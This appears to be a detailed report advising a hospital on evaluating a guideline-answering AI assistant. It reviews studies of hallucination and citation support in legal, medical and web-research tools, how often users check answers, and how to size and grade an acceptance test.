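Changing one number at a time shows where an improvement would help most:

| Change | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Users catch every error in the answers they check | 80 |
| Users check 40% of answers | 68 |
| Warnings direct the same 200 checks to 60 of the wrong answers | 52 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors | 42 |
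| The assistant makes half as many errors, but users check only 10% | 46 |
| Users check every answer | 20 |

When users check only one answer in five, making them better at spotting errors barely helps. Checking every answer helps most but takes five times as many checks. Halving the assistant's errors is the best improvement that requires no extra work from users, and it remains worthwhile even if they become complacent and check half as often. Users' skill matters much more once they check every answer. Raising the share of errors they catch from 80% to 90% would then halve the number that get through, from 20 to 10 in every 100 errors.

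Kim and colleagues found little sign that people do better than random at choosing which answers to check. When an answer came with links alone, people opened a link 27.9% of the time if the answer was wrong and 28.2% if it was right. A hospital therefore can't assume that the answers its nurses leave unchecked are the safe ones.

### What each design costs and catches

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the whole article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and another an explanation by a language model. The times below are for correct judgements. The last two columns are calculated from the study's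 averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| Help provided | Time per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 98% |

With the paragraphs, people took over a quarter less time without missing more errors, though they rejected more correct answers. They were fastest with the AI explanation but missed most of the errors. This was a hard test for the explanation because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify the answer. An explanation might do less harm if the model had to judge the answer neutrally.

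A link to a whole guideline would probably do worse on a ward than the whole article did here, because the articles were short and one reading helped with five answers. But people judged lists and summaries more accurately with the whole article than with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. When an answer combines several parts of a guideline, the nurse needs easy access to all of them.

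Highlighting can direct a reader to the right sentence in a long passage, but a program that highlights only support for the answer will make exceptions easier to miss. Chanda and colleagues avoided this by having a model highlight sentences relevant to the question or any of the possible answers, without telling it which answer the assistant had chosen.

Few people click on links to sources, and quotes beside claims remove the need to. Participants in interviews by Warren and colleagues preferred excerpts to bare links for this reason, and one said she probably wouldn't check a link if she was in a rush. None of these experiments measured how many more errors people catch with quotes than with links. The doctors who abandoned correct answers could see highlighted text, so a quote will help only if it covers every detail of the claim.

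Warnings could help people spend their limited time checking the answers most likely to be wrong. In tests on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 detected 84.4% of the citation errors they had planted. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. It also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), automatic checkers reliably find cases that don't exist, but they don't reliably find wrong page references or misrepresented content. People also find these errors hard to notice.

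The form of a warning also affects whether people check sources. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw the model's uncertainty broken down by individual relations clicked links less often than people who saw no uncertainty. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that the AI had already checked any highly confident answer. The assistant should therefore never label a claim "verified" just because its checker found no problem.

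Someone who has to sign a text takes responsibility for it but may not read it carefully. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts with errors. Checking worked much better for notes written by speech-recognition software. It reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology, probably because clinicians can compare such a note with a conversation they remember. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to notice even in these notes.

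A signature would be better evidence that the nurse had read the source if she first had to do something that requires reading it. For example, before showing a monitoring interval, the assistant could display the guideline's two sentences and ask her which one applies to her patient. Fok and Weld caution that forcing people to think harder takes time and can make them less satisfied, so the hospital should reserve this step for answers that could seriously harm a patient.

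### Whether checking cancels the time saved

One objection is that a nurse who has to check everything might as well read the guideline herself. Experience with AI drafts of messages to patients partly supports this. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing could cancel out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real use, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent. According to C4TBH, a more recent analysis of over 146,000 conversations found that drafts could even add editing work.

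But a doctor reviewing a draft has to compare it with the patient's record and her own judgement, which can take as long as writing the reply. Checking a fact in a guideline can take much less time than finding it. Suppose a nurse needs three minutes to find the rule about kidney tests by hand and ten seconds to read the assistant's answer. If she can check a quote and the paragraph around it in 30 seconds, she saves two minutes and 20 seconds. If the assistant gives her only a link to the whole guideline, and finding the passage takes two and a half minutes, she saves 20 seconds. She is also less likely to check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that clinicians defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify.

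When an answer summarises many documents, checking it can still take more time than the answer saves. In that case the assistant is more useful for finding the relevant sections than for summarising them.

As the assistant improves, the nurse also spends more time checking for each error she catches. If 10% of answers are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she needs an average of 12.5 checks to catch one, or about six minutes at 30 seconds each. If only 1% are wrong, she needs 125 checks, or just over an hour. Preventing a dangerous overdose is worth an hour of checking, but correcting the visiting hours is not. The hospital should require a check for doses, monitoring intervals and drug interactions, and let nurses decide whether to check when little is at stake.

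## How systems have scored in law, medicine and web research

How much a nurse's check matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Tests of complete systems in law, medicine and web research have found failure rates from about 3% to more than 60%. The tests differ in the systems they cover, the questions they use and how they define "failure". Vendors and researchers have argued about what counts as a failure most openly in law.

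### The Stanford test of legal research tools

American lawyers mostly search for cases on LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. By early 2024, both companies were selling assistants that retrieve legal documents and answer questions from them. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools. They registered their 202 questions before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools had already got wrong:

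- 80 general questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam
- 70 about law that varies between courts or has changed
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels

Each answer was graded by hand as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. An answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, but hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Any answer that contains a false statement is also hallucinated. An answer is incomplete if the tool declines to answer or cites nothing for its main points.

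This test is stricter than Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, which doesn't consider the quality of the source. A tool that correctly reports an overruled case still fails this test. But the test is also lenient, because Magesh and colleagues accepted a true answer even if it covered only part of the question. A tool could leave out an exception, like the one for patients over 75, without being marked down.

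| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was similar to Lexis+ AI's only because it so seldom gave a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The longer answers gave it more chances to make at least one mistake.

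Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool wrote that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the lost money counts as returned, and it cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which Missouri's Supreme Court struck that law down. A program that checks quotes word for word could easily have passed this answer, because the opinion does describe the law.

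The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out what had caused a hallucination. One answer could have several causes. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, because poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw would have gained more from a model that reasoned better, since reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's.

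Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that it writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw's citator flags. Without the citation, the lawyer has no warning that the rule comes from an overruled case. The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way if it filtered out withdrawn protocols only when adding citations.

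### What the vendors replied

LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It also repeated that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and explained that "linked" means the user can open the source through a hyperlink. If the tool can't match a citation to the company's database, it shows the citation without a link. The promise therefore concerns whether the cited document exists, which protects a lawyer from invented cases but not from the error about *Byrd*. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep the promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question.

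LexisNexis had a fairer complaint about timing. It released a new version of its retrieval system in late April 2024, just as the researchers finished testing the old one. LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing, because Lexis+ AI had given accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's main tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access several times, according to LawNext (2024). A company spokesperson then complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had misused Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides. The spokesperson called Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". When the researchers were able to test AI-Assisted Research, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law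 AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask, and suggested that the study used types of question that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, later proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) talking about "errors" rather than "hallucinations", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

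Thomson Reuters is right that the questions were hard. Magesh and colleagues chose them to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they don't offer their rates as estimates for everyday use. But the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers normally research, so strange questions don't explain the result. No one outside the company can check its 90% figure, because its reply didn't include the questions or the grades, and even if the figure is right, one answer in ten contained an error.

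### Newer legal tools

Both companies have since launched new assistants, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the Stanford study covers neither.

AI looks much better in a later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and had no incorrect elements. The four products scored between 79% and 81% and the lawyers scored 71%, according to Xira. ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the legal products, and beat them on five types of question.

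The market leaders were absent from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores will tend to be the good ones. A hospital choosing a product should ask for the right to publish the results of its own tests, or at least to share them with other hospitals.

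Some of the public evidence about CoCounsel comes from a Sixth Circuit case, *United States v. Farris* (2026). The judges became suspicious of a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". The lawyer admitted that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations didn't exist. It also claimed that the court had reversed a heavier sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges replaced the lawyer and refused to pay him for the appeal. A program that looks up quotations would have caught the three false ones, but someone had to read the earlier case to find the wrong outcome.

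One brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes more systematic work by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The models also conceded points their client didn't need to give up, an error no citation check can catch.

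### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about hallucinated material. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

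The total more than tripled in 11 months, but the number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest counts could still rise as he finds more decisions. He credits the fall to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Better models may not be the whole reason, because *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations didn't consistently become rarer, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best model from mid-2024. Lawyers may also be checking more, or using tools that search real cases.

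UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 40% of 1,058 American cases by June 2026 to lawyers and about 60% to people representing themselves. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. A senior crown prosecutor cited a case that didn't exist, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

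Most of the tools Charlotin can identify are probably general chatbots, but for April 2026 his database also lists CoCounsel, Protégé and another LexisNexis product as the tools behind filings with invented cases. Lawyers in trouble don't always accurately report what software they used, and one blamed a computer virus that month. These entries are therefore a reason to test the products, but they don't measure their reliability.

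False cases can get into a professional corpus without anyone attacking it. In 2023, a judge punished two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases to his decision as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fake case's full text, with working links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. The hospital could make the same mistake if a training handout that shows a wrong dose as a warning ended up among its protocols.

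Invented cases are the easiest mistake to prevent, and they make up most of Charlotin's counts. Hicks describes a free program that checks whether a case exists by looking up its citation among more than 18 million others. The lawyer still has to read the case and check a citator.

### Medicine

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of whether models' sources support their medical statements, found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, describe this range as the share of citations without full support. The difference matters because a long response fails if a single statement in it lacks support, even when nearly all of its citations are good.

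Systems that answer from a fixed set of medical documents have done better when clinicians judged correctness. In the Mayo Clinic's test of postoperative questions, the best system answered about 97% correctly, but it was right on only 15 of the 20 emergencies. Quoting the evidence was harder, and in the clinical quotation study the best model's quotes fully supported fewer than four in five of its claims.

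Results from deployed tools are rarer, and they measure something different. Penda Health's study in Kenya counted clinicians' errors, not the tool's. A tool that makes many errors can still reduce clinicians' errors if they ignore its bad advice and use the rest. Fewer clinical errors is the more useful result for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but the builder can't tell from it which part to fix.

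### The open web

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four early generative search engines, including Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Today's research agents search many times and write long reports. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as agents, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. It then recorded whether the link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the facts. These are the results for eight of the models:

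| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

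For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a relevant page therefore learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true. The three open models produced a report with valid citations for at most 40% of the questions.

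Onweller and colleagues then limited how many times two of the models could use their tools. The percentages are the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, whatever the limit. The researchers conclude that too much material causes the models to mix up facts from different sources.

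The measurements have several weaknesses. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge model's decisions to adjust it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Its relevance check covered only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the fact check. If it applied there too, a claim taken from the middle of a long document would fail even if the document supported it.

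A strict judge would lower the scores at every limit, so it can't explain the decline by itself. The decline could come from something that changes as the agent searches more. For example, longer searches may lead to longer documents, with more facts beyond the 5,000th character. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which could penalise reports that put one link at the end of a long paragraph.

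The samples may also be small. The paper doesn't give the number of claims at each limit, but 30 supported claims out of 49 would give 61.2%, and 29 out of 47 would give 61.7%. With so few claims, the true rate behind the 61.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 74%. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the size of Claude Opus 4.6's fall is much less certain. The finding gives the hospital a good reason to compare short and long searches on its own questions before paying for long ones.

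### What each test counts as a failure

These results can't go into one ranking, because each test scores something different:

| Test | What it scores | What fails | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | A whole answer | Any false statement, or a source that doesn't support the answer or no longer applies | Omissions |
| Vals AI, accuracy score | A whole answer | Any incorrect element | Poor citations, which have their own score |
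| SourceCheckup | A whole answer | Any statement without full support | Errors in the sources |
| Onweller and colleagues | One claim and its link | Facts that the page contradicts, lacks or leaves uncertain | Omissions, uncited claims and errors in the sources |
| Charlotin's database | A court case | Hallucinated material that a court noticed | Everything that no court noticed |

Suppose the nurse says her patient is 80, and the assistant answers "within two weeks" with a link to the guideline. Onweller and colleagues' test would pass this claim because the page contains the two-week rule, but the Stanford test would fail it because the claim is false for this patient. If she doesn't mention the age, the Stanford test would probably pass the answer too, even though it omits the exception she needs.

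Scoring whole answers also produces much higher failure rates than scoring claims. If errors were independent of each other:

answers without a failure = (claims without a failure)^(claims per answer)

If a system supports 95% of its claims and its errors are independent, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of its ten-claim answers will be fully supported, and about 36% of its 20-claim answers. A vendor could then truthfully advertise 95% while a critic reported that 40% of the ten-claim answers contain something unsupported. The gap between the two figures is usually smaller in practice, because real errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

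Three models were in both Onweller and colleagues' web test and the clinical quotation study. GPT-5.4 supported 47.7% of its claims on the web and 75.6% from the guidelines, and GPT-5 mini supported 38.9% and 78.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 supported 68.9% on the web but only 24.9% from the guidelines, largely because it often didn't give its quotes in the required format. The two studies also define support differently, so the differences in score don't measure the benefit of a narrow corpus.

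Limiting a legal tool to one subject isn't enough to make it reliable. Many court opinions were correct when written but are wrong now, or are correct only in another state. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether an authority justifies a claim for the court, date and type of proceeding in question. Eswaran and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a source supports a claim from whether it was the right source to use. The hospital would similarly check whether a protocol was in force for a given ward and patient, which is far easier than the lawyer's task because the hospital controls its few hundred documents. The main advantage of a narrow system may be that its owner can test it properly.

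### A test plan for the hospital

1. Define failure before running the test. An answer fails if it is false for the patient described, if its source doesn't support it or isn't the protocol in force, or if it leaves out a condition that would change what the nurse does. Count refusals separately, since a tool can avoid errors by answering very little.
2. Draw a random sample of questions that nurses have really asked. Build a second set of difficult ones, with exceptions, recent changes, false premises and questions the documents don't answer. The random sample estimates the error rate on the wards. The difficult set finds faults, and nobody should quote its score as an error rate. Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers were in effect arguing about which of these two sets to use.
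3. Have pharmacists write the correct answers, with the points each must include, before they see the assistant's.
4. Have two pharmacists grade every answer separately and a third settle disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed. In the Stanford test, a fourth grader agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of 48 answers.
5. Record whether the search, the reading or the citation caused each failure, so that the builder knows what to repair.

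The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer must be. For an expected failure rate p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

If the hospital expects 5% of answers to fail and wants to measure that rate to within two percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or 457 questions. Rounding up to 500 allows for some unusable ones. If the two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every answer, grading takes about 83 hours in total.

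Suppose 25 of the 500 answers fail, which is 5%. A good method for low rates is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 3.4% to 7.3%. If the hospital accepts a failure rate of at most 5%, this result isn't good enough, because the true rate could well be 7%. With 500 questions, the hospital should accept the assistant only if 15 or fewer answers fail, which keeps the top of the interval at or below 4.9%. The same formula, applied to the Stanford test's 202 questions, gives roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's tool, on questions like those in the test.

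The unit of analysis here is the answer, because one bad passage can spoil every claim in it. Five hundred answers with four claims each therefore aren't 2,000 independent tests.

A small but dangerous group of questions needs a sample of its own. The Mayo Clinic's 15 correct answers out of 20 emergencies give an interval of 53% to 89%, which is too wide to be of much use. The hospital could instead test 250 questions about patients over 75 and 250 about everyone else, then weight the results by how often nurses ask each kind. If 10% of the first group fail, 4% of the second group fail, and one real question in ten concerns a patient over 75, the overall rate is:

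0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%

The hospital would report the 10% separately, and might decide that the assistant should always show the full protocol for those patients.

A test of 500 answers is too small to rule out very rare errors. Even if none contains a potentially fatal error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 answers without such an error. The hospital should therefore require a check of the source for high-risk answers even after a perfect test, and give nurses an easy way to report errors.

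When the vendor changes the model, the hospital should put the same questions to both versions and look at the ones that only one version gets wrong. Suppose the new version corrects 18 old failures and introduces 7 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new one is probably better overall. The hospital should still read the 7 new failures before switching, because one of them might be a dosing error. It should also withhold some questions from the vendor, because Magesh and colleagues warn that a company can fix the particular errors a test has revealed without fixing the underlying problem.
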